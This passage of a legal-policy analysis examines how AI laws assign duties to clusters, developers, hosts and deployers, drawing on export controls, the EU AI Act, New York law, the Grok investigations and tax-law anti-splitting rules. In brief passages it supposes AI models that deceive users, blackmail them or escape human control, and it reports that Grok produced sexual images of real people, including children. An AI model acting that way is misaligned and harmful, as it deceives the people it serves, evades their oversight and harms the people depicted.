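American air-pollution law has dealt with a similar question since the 1970s. A large source of pollution needs a much stricter permit than a small one, so a company may prefer to describe its plant as several small sources. Regulators treat activities as a single source if they belong to the same industrial group, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are under common control.

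Judges have read "adjacent" literally. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had treated a gas plant and about 100 wells, some of them eight miles away, as one because the wells supplied the plant and they all worked as a single operation. A federal appeals court rejected this, holding that adjacency is about physical distance, however closely two sites depend on each other.

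The agency has also narrowed what counts as common control. In 2018 it advised that a landfill and a neighbouring company that processed the landfill's gas were separate. It said that control meant the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution rules, which economic dependence alone did not establish, and that neither company had that power over the other.

The dispute over xAI's gas turbines shows that the need for a permit can depend on which equipment a regulator counts together. xAI brought turbines to Memphis to power Colossus, and by 2025 campaigners had counted as many as 35. The county health department treated turbines that stayed for less than a year as exempt. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights group, announced that it intended to sue, arguing that the turbines together were a major source and had needed a permit from the beginning. The department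 gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines in July. One company was using all the turbines on one site, so adjacency and control were not the difficulty.

They matter more at Colossus II. The data centre is in Memphis, but some of its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where an xAI affiliate, MZX Tech, runs them. Common control is easy to show because the companies have the same parent, and the sites are close together. A power plant and a data centre belong to different industrial groups, but the agency has traditionally put a supporting plant in the same group as the business it mainly supplies. There is a good case for treating the two sites as a single source, yet a county department issues permits in Memphis and a state agency issues them in Southaven.

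For Alder, this test would count two buildings next door to each other as one unit and two buildings 50 miles apart as separate units. Using distance makes some sense for smoke, since its effects depend on where it comes out, but very little for a training run. A better test for an AI law would be whether the buildings can work on the same run. The law would have to state that test expressly, because the court in *Summit* refused to read a test of function into a word about distance.

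### Who has the duty when several companies share a cluster?

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how far financing can separate ownership from use. In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent. The venture leases the site to Meta and is spending about $27 billion, mostly borrowed from bond investors, on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. The first leases last only four years, but Meta promised to compensate investors, up to a limit, if it leaves during the first 16 years and the site has lost value.

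Meta manages the construction and the property, but it does not consolidate the venture in its accounts because it concluded that it lacks power over the activities that most affect the venture's economic results. An AI law that borrowed this accounting test would treat the venture as outside Meta's group.

A duty on the owner of the data centre would fall on the joint venture, which has buildings and investors but no reason to employ anyone who understands AI training. The venture does not own the chips, so a duty on whoever possesses them would fall on Meta. In SpaceX's lease of December 2026, by contrast, the entity that Apollo manages owns the equipment and SpaceX uses it. Under the wording of Biden's order, both might have had to report, the entity because it acquired the chips and SpaceX because it possesses them. Two reports about one cluster do little harm, but only a company with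 access to the machines can carry out a duty to stop a training run.

SB 1047 placed its computing-cluster duties on the operator, which is usually the best choice. The operator knows its customer, can see how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and can switch them off. It can also check a developer's figures. If Alder Research rented all 120,000 chips for 48 days, the run cannot have used more than 5×10^26 operations in 16-bit format, whatever Alder reports.

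But the bill did not define "operates", and large rentals make the word hard to apply. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates at about 300,000 H100 equivalents. If SpaceX's engineers run the machines, SpaceX is the operator and Anthropic is its customer. If a tenant runs all the software and the landlord only supplies power and repairs, the tenant may be the operator, with no customer to identify. A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring anyone who lets another company use the chips to identify that company.

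A cluster law removes one difficulty that the company-based laws have with the Alder group, which is deciding whether Alder Holdings controls Alder Compute through its half share. If Alder Compute runs the chips, it has the duty, whoever controls it.

### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

The cluster rules now in force are export controls. For years, export controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this to opinions from 2009 and 2014 in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in another country.

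In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to close this gap (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then used its existing powers to issue a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule covers advanced chips supplied to data centres anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a licence if they know that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

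Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million TPP. That equals 750 of Alder's chips, compared with the 100,000 needed to meet Biden's definition. Suppose Alder Compute opens a site in Malaysia and rents 2,000 chips to a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. Those chips total 32 million TPP, so the rental needs a licence even though the customer is not itself a Chinese company.

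Dividing the chips among four sites would not necessarily avoid the limit, which applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Air-pollution law has no such test of function. But sites without these links count separately, so a customer could rent 500 chips at each of four unconnected data centres and coordinate them itself. Each operator might not know about the other three. Morrison Foerster already advises companies with several sites to consider whether to keep the chips that serve these customers apart from the rest.

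The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre later starts to provide this much computing power to such a customer, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. BIS therefore does not have to choose in advance who must apply, but a data centre's owner and its operator may each expect the other to do so.

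BIS also keeps separate lists of foreign companies that cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. A listed company could often avoid the licence requirement by having an unlisted subsidiary place the order. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent. The restrictions would apply if two listed companies owned 25 percent each, but not if a single listed company owned 49 percent, even if it effectively controlled the company.

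The Affiliates Rule had operated for about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the same truce. The rule on remote access remains in force, so in December 2026 someone must obtain a licence before a Chinese-owned subsidiary can rent 750 advanced chips abroad. For other goods, the subsidiary of a listed company is not automatically subject to the restrictions on its parent.

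A 50 percent test is easier to apply than a test of control, because a supplier can often check ownership in share registers. But in a company like Alder Compute, each owner could avoid the test by selling a single share. The ultimate-parent test would reach a subsidiary through any number of intermediate companies, but it is hard to identify one ultimate parent when two owners have half each.

### Most computing power does not go to frontier AI

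A cluster definition also covers many machines that have nothing to do with frontier models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half between them. Companies and researchers use many of the other chips to recommend posts and advertisements, run smaller companies' models or do research in fields such as biology. The frontier developers' share also includes chips used to answer users' questions, so an even smaller share is used to train frontier models.

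These are shares of computing power, not of clusters, so they do not show how many of the very largest clusters train frontier models. That proportion could be much higher, and Epoch AI expects it to rise. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

How much the objection matters depends on the duty. It would be wasteful to require every operator of 100,000 chips to write a safety framework about biological weapons when many use their chips only to rank videos. But requiring operators to report a cluster's location and know their largest customers would add little extra work, since companies that rent out chips worth billions of dollars already know who pays them. Regulators also have reason to want reports from clusters that do other work, because their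 owners can switch them to training within days.

BIS has tried to separate the uses by exempting commercial recommender systems from its rule on remote access. Such an exemption requires someone to check what the chips are doing. Recommender systems now use much the same software as language models, so an operator may not be able to tell the two apart without looking at its customer's work. Belfield's anonymised usage reports would help only partly, since they would show that a chip was busy but not what it was computing.

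A cluster rule also stops covering a model if its developer moves it to a small enough cluster after training. At one byte per weight, the flagship's trillion weights fit in the memory of 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers. Alder Research could train the model in a cluster that the government had inspected, then send the weights to a hosting company with only those two servers, far too few to meet any of the American definitions.

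## What happens when obligations attach to deployment?

A hosting company with two servers is too small to fall under any of the cluster rules, but it could offer the flagship model to thousands of users. A law that attaches obligations to deployment might still cover the company, because such a law applies where people get access to a model, regardless of who trained it or how few chips it runs on. However, lawmakers use "deployment" and related words for three different acts: placing a model on a market, hosting it for users, and using it for a particular purpose.

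### Placing, hosting and using

The EU AI Act attaches its model duties to placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as making a model or an AI system available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives nine examples, including selling access through an API or a cloud service, uploading the weights to a public repository, and building the model into a phone app.

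Under the EU AI Act, "putting into service" means supplying an AI system to its first user, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose. The term covers systems, such as a finished chat application, but not the models inside them. Article 1 lists use separately from placing on the market and putting into service. The Act calls an organisation that uses a system its "deployer", whereas under New York law a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party. If a law firm buys a chatbot for its staff, the deployer is the firm under EU law but the developer under New York law.

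Neither law imposes much on a company just for hosting a model. Only the first supply counts as placing a model on the EU market, so a second company that later hosts the same model there does not place it again. The Act's duties for distributors apply to those who make a system available, not a model. In New York, a host that trained nothing has no duties, as with Elm.

China's rules are the clearest working example of regulating the service. Since August 2023, they have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether or not those companies trained the model. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose published list had 302 services by the end of 2024. An app that calls another company's filed model through an API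 normally needs only a simpler local registration, but it must display the model's name and filing number. The rules are mainly meant to control content, but a safety regulator could use the same method to see which services run on which models.

Laws on use apply to a particular activity. Maldonado lists examples from Colorado, Illinois and California in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for these decisions.

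| Law | Act that counts | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | First supply in the EU in the course of business | Provider of the model |
| EU AI Act, systems | Supply to the first user, or own use in the EU | Provider of the system |
| New York | Making a frontier model available to a third party | Frontier developer |
| China | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Company offering the service |
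| Illinois Human Rights Act | Using AI in employment decisions | Employer |

### Is it better to regulate use?

Supporters of use-based rules argue that harm depends mostly on context. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares a large Ford truck with a small Fiat. The truck is heavier and more powerful, but a careful driver taking it down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour is much safer than an inexperienced teenager driving the Fiat at 90. Traffic law therefore sets the same speed limits for both. Similarly, a small model that helps run a hospital could do more harm than a huge one that is never deployed outside a laboratory, yet a compute threshold would cover only the huge one.

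Use-based rules also leave developers free to experiment. If only uses were regulated, Alder Research could train a model of any size by any method without writing a safety framework. Duties would begin when, for example, a hospital used the model to decide which patients to treat first. The hospital knows who its patients are and what happens to them, so it can notice some harms that Alder Research would never see.

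But the comparison with cars also supports regulating developers. Speed limits work alongside safety standards for manufacturers, because a driver can't tell whether the brakes have a design fault. Frazier and Reddie accept that training determines many of a model's biases and limitations, and that later fine-tuning only partly corrects them. In their example, a model trained mostly on English-language records from North American hospitals may work badly in rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Their approach therefore still needs developers' cooperation. They want developers to disclose where their training data came from, how old it is and which fields it covers, so that an industry body or a government institute could rate models for particular uses.

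Ball and Ramakrishnan think the problem is worse for frontier risks. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and its users would have little chance of discovering this. They might even be its victims, and it makes little sense to make people responsible for preventing an AI system from blackmailing them. Legislators would also have to predict the dangerous uses of a technology that may create new kinds of business and research. Many of the worst uses, such as releasing a virus, are already crimes, and people who plan them are unlikely to comply with a requirement to complete an impact assessment.

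Their other objection is that use-based rules can spread duties across the whole economy. Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system made decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking, healthcare and education. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it might have covered asking a chatbot to help write a job advertisement, or posting the advertisement on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees it.

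Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business in this position, but they also say the bill exempted businesses that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small, which weakens their example. In some industries, though, a company loses that status with only a few million dollars in annual revenue. Many companies just above the limit would have had to answer technical questions that experts find hard, with no AI specialist to help. Texas later enacted HB 149, a narrower law that mostly bans intentionally harmful uses and does not require private companies to write impact assessments.

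The number of companies a law covers matters less if the duty is light. The Illinois employment rule applies to employers with even one employee, but it requires only that they not discriminate and that they tell their staff about the AI. HB 1709 would have been expensive because it combined very broad coverage with heavy paperwork.

Maldonado would keep frontier laws, which cover models whose capabilities create exceptional risks, separate from laws covering harms from how people deploy AI. This division is sensible for the risks considered here, because an employer can check whether its hiring is fair, but only the developer can investigate whether training has made a model deceptive.

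### Models that never leave the company

A law that applies when a model reaches the market may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Suppose Alder Research trains a successor to its flagship model and uses it only to write code and design experiments for later models. The successor could escape human control even if Alder never sold it.

People disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such a model. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Alder's critics could argue that the successor is essential because it writes the code for models that Alder will sell. Alder could reply that its engineers would have built those models anyway, only more slowly.

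A second argument for coverage rests on the term "putting into service", which includes a company's own use of a system. According to the Act's introductory text, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal coding assistant based on the successor might be such a system. But the same text exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. Own use counts only if it happens in the EU, so Alder could avoid coverage on this basis by keeping the assistant in its California office. For a model that only researchers outside the EU use, the case against coverage is stronger, though no court has ruled on it.

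The American state laws avoid this argument because their internal-use duties don't depend on a sale. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". The framework must also address the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Any report of a critical safety incident must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. Alder Research would therefore have duties for the successor from the start, as long as training it took more than 10^26 operations.

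These duties apply mainly to large developers, which leaves out Birch, the laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue. Birch's model took 1.5×10^26 operations, 15 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but Birch sells nothing, so its internal work can't be essential to a product. Birch therefore probably has no duties in the EU either, unless the work affects people's rights there. China's rules would not cover Birch either, because they exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

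New York's exception for models that outsiders receive mainly for development or evaluation leaves another possible gap. Alder Research might offer the successor to 5,000 paying customers as a "research preview", collect their ratings and claim that it has not deployed the model. A court would probably look at what the customers paid for and how they used the model. If most of them used it for ordinary work, evaluation was not the primary purpose, and Alder Research should have published a transparency report.

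### Alder Hosting serves Europe from abroad

Suppose Alder Hosting runs the flagship on servers in Texas and sells API access to companies in France. It has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. The AI Act still applies, because it covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are.

It is less obvious which Alder company is the provider. A provider must develop a model, or have it developed, and place it on the market under its own name. Alder Research developed the flagship but sells nothing to outsiders, and Alder Hosting sells access without having developed any model. On a literal reading, each could claim to meet only half the definition.

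The European Commission's examples close most of this gap. Alder Hosting would be the provider if it asked Alder Research to develop the flagship on its behalf and then put the model on the market. Alder Research would normally be the provider if it developed the model for its own purposes and then supplied it to Alder Hosting. A company that only runs an online repository does not become the provider when a developer uploads a model to it. If Alder and Cedar trained a model through a consortium that placed it on the market, the provider would usually be the coordinator or the consortium. The examples do not bind courts, but a court is unlikely to decide that a model on sale across the EU has no provider.

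If Alder Hosting were the company responsible, it would need Alder Research's help to describe the training data or evaluate the model. The Act caps the fine at 3 percent of sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alder Hosting's own sales are $200 million, and 3 percent of that is only $6 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million. If the Commission could count the whole group's sales of at least $800 million, the maximum would be at least $24 million.

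A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation, answers requests from the Commission's AI Office and cooperates with its inquiries. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Requiring a representative gives regulators somebody to contact in the EU, but it doesn't guarantee that they can collect a fine, because the Commission fines the provider, not the representative.

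The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A provider with valuable European customers has good reason to obey, but much less if it earns little in the EU and keeps no assets there. China's rules address this problem more directly by allowing the regulator to have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese law.

### A deployer that cannot pay

Alder could instead license the flagship to Fir, an independent company with $1 million in assets, which would sell access under its own name. Fir is a shell deployer, a company with few assets that offers a model to the public so that duties or liability fall on it and not on the developer. (Banking law has dealt with the reverse arrangement, in which a lender uses a bank's name.)

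The threat of paying damages gives such a company little reason to be careful. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone uses Fir's service to cause $500 million in damage. Better monitoring would cost $200,000 a year and halve that chance, preventing an average of $5 million in damage a year. But Fir can't lose more than the $1 million it has, so monitoring would reduce its own average loss by only $10,000 a year. A company that could pay the full $500 million would buy the monitoring, but Fir saves money by going without it.

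Economists call a company in Fir's position judgment-proof. If the damage happened, the victims could recover at most a fifth of one percent of their losses from Fir. A large fine would have little more effect than a small one, because Fir could not pay either. Its owners could also close it and start again under another name. The prospect of losing Fir's future profits might make them more careful, but a company created only to absorb liability may not have many profits to lose.

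New York's frontier law mostly avoids this problem by leaving its duties with the developer. Because Fir is a third party, supplying the flagship to Fir counts as deployment, so Alder Research still owes the transparency and incident reports. However, Fir has no duties under the law, and Alder could blame Fir in a lawsuit over the harm.

In the EU, the answer depends on where Alder supplies the model and on what the licence permits.

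| What Alder Research does | Who is the provider when Fir sells a product in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Supplies the flagship to Fir in the EU | Alder Research |
| Supplies it outside the EU and does not exclude the EU market | Alder Research |
| Supplies it outside the EU and clearly excludes the EU market | Fir |

The rule in the last row ensures that a model has a provider even when its developer wants to stay out of Europe. The European Commission requires the developer's exclusion of the EU to be "clear and unequivocal", and to cover building the model into systems meant for the EU. If Fir then puts the flagship in a chatbot and sells the chatbot in France, Fir takes on the developer's duties, including evaluating the model and managing its systemic risks. Fir would have to do this without having trained the model, and it has only $1 million in assets, while the maximum fine is at least €15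 million.

Alder could try to exploit this rule by writing an exclusion that it doesn't expect Fir to obey. Suppose the licence bans sales in the EU, but Alder accepts a share of Fir's French revenue every month and never complains. The guidelines don't cover this case. The Commission could reasonably argue that Alder has not unequivocally excluded a market it knowingly earns money from. That argument would be much weaker if Alder charged a flat fee and didn't ask where Fir's customers lived.

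Fir could also become the provider by modifying the flagship heavily enough to meet the Commission's one-third test. But if Fir fine-tuned the model through Alder's API, the weights would stay on Alder's servers, and the Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the modification. Alder would therefore find it hard to shift the duties to Fir while keeping control of the model.

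### Meta's Llama licence

Meta has tried to exclude some EU users through its licence for Llama 4, a family of models whose weights it published in April 2025. The licence's use policy grants no rights in Meta's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. All the Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the restriction covers the whole family, but it does not apply to end users of products that contain the models.

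So an American company can build a chatbot on Llama 4 and sell it to people in France, but a French company can't build the same product. Meta has excluded certain developers but not the EU market, so under the Commission's test it would probably be the provider of the model in the American company's chatbot. If a French company used Llama 4 in breach of the licence, Meta would have a better argument that the French company was the provider, because Meta had clearly refused it permission.

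The licence also requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out to ask Meta for separate permission. This affects only a few companies, but the European Commission lists user-number limits among the terms that disqualify a licence as open-source under the Act. Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. The largest published Llama 4 training run took about 4×10^24 operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, so Llama 4 might otherwise have qualified for this exemption. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

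### Grok, X and xAI

The investigations of Grok in 2026 tested how regulators divide responsibility when one company develops a model and another offers it on its platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked the Grok chatbot to undress people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. xAI developed Grok and offered it as a standalone service, and X built a version into its platform.

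British and EU online safety laws both put duties on platforms, according to the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, therefore opened its case on 12 January 2026 against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) names that company as the provider of X and covers whether it properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected its users.

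Three weeks later, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by xAI's standalone service. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services that let users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. An image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, and that other users can't see, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic. The same model could therefore make the same image with different legal results, depending on whether the user asked for it on X or in the separate app.

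CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, another law firm's note, concludes that xAI's service falls outside the Act altogether. That goes further than Ofcom, which was still considering whether xAI had broken the rule that services publishing pornography must check users' ages. But that rule doesn't protect the people shown in such images, because age checks only keep children from seeing them.

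X and xAI had belonged to the same group since March 2025, but this did not help Ofcom because the Act applies according to what each service allows people to do, not who owns it. The division also separated the legal duty from the people best able to fix the model. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Other British laws also covered developers and users. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI that covers the development of Grok as well as its deployment. On 6 February 2026, it became a crime to create or request a sexual image of an adult without that person's consent.

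By October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles complaints. It did so after X changed its systems to block pornography for users who were under 18 or had not verified their age, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which draws partly on a Reuters report. Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users stated that the person had not consented. Ofcom has yet to decide whether X broke the law.

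The EU's case depends on whether Grok is part of X's service. The European Commission opened the case on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services and related systems. X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok's developer, xAI, identified three variants of Grok, and concluded that each was either part of X's service or a related system, which would mean X should have assessed them all. The Commission had not decided the case by early December. If it accepts X's omission, other platforms could leave an AI feature out of their risk reports by treating it as another company's service.

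The EU has banned AI tools that undress people in photographs. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. Because it is part of the AI Act, it can apply to a standalone chatbot as well as to one inside a social network. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much unless regulators first enforce the ones they already have.

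## What did tax law learn about companies that split themselves up?

Tax authorities have dealt for decades with businesses that divide one activity among several companies, much as a social network might describe its chatbot as another company's service. They have usually counted the parts together, as the American AI laws do with affiliates' revenue. Deciding which parts to count took several attempts, and AI legislators can learn as much from the failed attempts as from the successful ones.

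### Ten companies and ten exemptions

In the 1960s, American companies paid a 22 percent tax on all taxable income and a 26 percent surtax on income above $25,000. The surtax exemption therefore saved each company up to $6,500 a year. A business with $250,000 in taxable income owed $113,500 as a single company but $55,000 if it spread the income evenly over ten. In 1967 The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, cited an estimate that businesses claiming multiple exemptions in this way cost the government $100 million to $200 million.

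Until 1964, whether a business could keep its extra exemptions depended on why it had split up. The reason was hard to establish, as a government lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court, and owners often had a respectable one, such as limiting their liability. New York's 2025 bill would have had the same problem, because its clause on corporate structures also depended on purpose.

Congress replaced the question of purpose with what the lawyer called a "precise mathematical test" of ownership. Companies that met the test were a controlled group and had to share one exemption or pay a 6 percent penalty for keeping separate ones. The penalty applied only to the income that escaped the surtax, so the ten companies would have paid $15,000 and still saved $43,500. In the 1969 act, Congress withdrew the extra exemptions over six years and left each group with one, according to the Joint Committee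 on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970).

Companies with a common parent were fairly easy to identify, but it was harder to write a test for companies that had no parent and belonged to the same people. The 1964 test covered them only if one person owned at least 80 percent of each, so an owner could escape it by giving a partner slightly more than 20 percent of one company. In 1969 Congress extended the test to companies where up to five people together owned at least 80 percent of each and had identical holdings of more than 50 percent. Identical holdings are calculated by taking the smaller of each person's stakes in the two companies and adding them together. If Ann owns 60 percent of one company and 20 percent of another, and Ben owns the remaining 40 and 80 percent, their identical holdings are 20 plus 40, or 60 percent.

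The wider test still missed an obvious case. Arthur Vogel owned about 77 percent of a fertilizer company and had 87.5 percent of the votes in a popcorn company. Richard Crain, who was unrelated to him, owned the rest of the fertilizer company but no popcorn shares. In *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that Crain's shares could not count towards the 80 percent because he did not own part of both companies. Vogel's own stake in the fertilizer company was below 80 percent, so the companies were not a group. The government objected that the answer would have changed if Crain had owned a single popcorn share. The court replied that Congress had chosen a mechanical formula, and that such a formula always has a sharp dividing line.

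Congress revised the definition in 2004 (Federal Register, 2006). The current text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, requires only that five or fewer people own more than 50 percent, which would make Vogel's companies a group. Congress introduced a single corporate tax rate in 2017, so companies can no longer split up to use a lower rate more than once. Section 1561 of the Internal Revenue Code now limits only a credit for accumulated earnings.

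New York's affiliate test would have covered Vogel from the start, because he controlled both companies. But it may be weaker than the tax test when several people own two companies together. Suppose three founders each own a third of Alder Research and a third of Alder Apps. None of them controls either company alone, so New York would have to show that they act in concert, while the tax test only requires adding up their shares.

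### How often do companies really split?

Value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on sales from which a business deducts the VAT it has paid on its purchases. Japan introduced one in April 1989, at 3 percent, and offered a simpler calculation to companies with annual sales of up to 500 million yen, about $3.3 million at the time. The simpler method assumed that purchases made up 80 percent of sales. A company with 500 million yen in sales and purchases equal to 65 percent of sales would have owed 5.25 million yen under the ordinary method but only 3 million under the simpler one, a saving of about $15,000 a year.

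In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, Onji (2006) studied whether large businesses split themselves up to qualify. Onji first compared about 13,800 companies in listed corporate groups before the tax with about 15,900 after it, adjusting for changes in their industry, age and size. The share with sales of 400 to 500 million yen was 8.7 percent higher afterwards, and the share with sales between 500 million and a billion was 5 percent lower. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when the 500-million-yen threshold no longer existed, found no such shift. The published version, Onji (2009), also reports that companies clustered just below the threshold.

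Because clustering could also mean that companies had stopped growing, Onji examined 7,619 subsidiaries founded by publicly listed groups between 1985 and 1998. He estimated that tax had motivated 10.7 to 12.7 percent of those founded between July 1988 and March 1991. The response peaked 8 to 16 months after the tax began. In one trucking group, a new subsidiary had the same address, telephone number and company representative as an existing one. Their combined sales were 529 million yen, slightly too high for a single company to qualify.

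Japan had a rule for adding a new company's sales to its parent's, but it applied only if the parent had paid for the new company's shares with assets instead of cash and related parties held most of those shares. A parent could avoid the rule by paying cash. Onji's figures therefore show how companies behave when the rules against splitting are weak. They also show little response among groups with large parents, for which $15,000 hardly justified the effort of splitting.

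A frontier developer is much larger than any of these companies, so the Japanese figures can't predict how many developers would restructure, but the motive may be relevant. Suzuki and Kawakubo (2021), in *Are SMEs Avoiding Compliance Costs?*, studied Japanese manufacturers over several VAT reforms and attributed their response mainly to compliance costs. An AI law offers no tax saving, but it imposes compliance costs too, and one that required extensive testing could give even a large developer a reason to reorganise.

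Britain's tax authority, HMRC, can treat several businesses as one for VAT. A company must register for VAT once its taxable sales in a year exceed £90,000. TaxationWeb, a trade publication, describes a laundrette business in which every shop traded below the threshold and none paid VAT. HMRC once had to be satisfied that avoiding tax was one of the main reasons for such a split, but Parliament removed that condition in 1997. Officials must now show that an artificial separation resulted in avoidance, but not that anyone intended it, according to HMRC's internal manual *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*.

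Under the *Value Added Tax Act 1994, Schedule 1* (1994), whether a separation is artificial depends on how closely financial, economic and organisational links bind the businesses. If it is artificial, the tax authority can direct that the businesses count as a single taxable person. Each member is then liable for the whole tax bill and is treated as having broken any rule the combined business breaks. If the owners later add another company, the authority can use a supplementary direction to include it from the day it started trading.

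The original direction can't apply to the past, so the owners keep whatever they saved before it. The tax authority has a second route if the businesses were never really separate. According to HMRC, a court in 1997 accepted that a tribunal should look at "substance and reality", including whether the businesses dealt with each other at arm's length. The accountancy firm Monahans warns in *VAT & Disaggregation* (2019) that when one person has carried on both trades all along, the authority can backdate registration by up to 20 years.

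### A warehouse here and a sales company there

Multinationals have divided themselves by function as well as by size. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or a factory. Treaties traditionally exempted places that a company used only for storage, delivery or other preparatory work. A group could have one company own a warehouse, a second promote the goods and a third sign the sales contracts abroad. Each foreign company could then argue that it had no permanent establishment, even though the group ran a complete business in the country.

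The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed an anti-fragmentation rule in 2015 and added it to its model tax treaty in 2017. The rule removes the exception if the company or a closely related one carries out complementary activities in the same country as part of "a cohesive business operation". It applies only if one of them already has a permanent establishment there or their combined activities amount to more than preparatory work.

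In one of the OECD's examples, a foreign manufacturer owns a small warehouse and its local subsidiary runs a shop. When a customer buys a large appliance, the shop's staff collect it from the warehouse. Storage alone would be exempt, but the rule treats the warehouse as a permanent establishment because its work complements the shop's. The two companies remain separate, and the country can tax only the part of the manufacturer's profit that belongs to the warehouse, which may be small.

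Countries could add the rule to their existing treaties by signing a multilateral convention. More than 100 have signed it, but the rule is optional and changes a treaty only if both countries accept it. Dozens of countries accepted it, including the United Kingdom. Canada opted out, and the United States never signed the convention.

A similar test could help with Alder Hosting's sales to France, where Alder Research and Alder Hosting can each claim to meet only half of the EU's definition of a provider. An anti-fragmentation rule would count the two companies' activities together because they are complementary parts of one business. But the OECD's rule would not help with Elm or Fir, because it treats companies as closely related only if one controls the other or owns more than half of it, or if the same owner controls both.

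The convention also has an optional rule for construction sites, which typically become permanent establishments after 12 months. Groups had divided long projects into shorter contracts for different subsidiaries. The rule adds together the time that closely related companies spend on connected work at one site, ignoring periods of 30 days or less. An AI law could likewise add up the operations that several subsidiaries perform in turn on the same model.

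### Using the accounts a group already has

Most large groups publish consolidated accounts, which present a parent and the companies it controls as one business. Consolidation means adding up the group's revenue and leaving out sales between its members. New York's law does not mention leaving out those sales. If Alder Apps paid Alder Research $300 million for the flagship, adding the companies' gross revenues would count that money twice, once when customers paid Apps and again when Apps paid Research.

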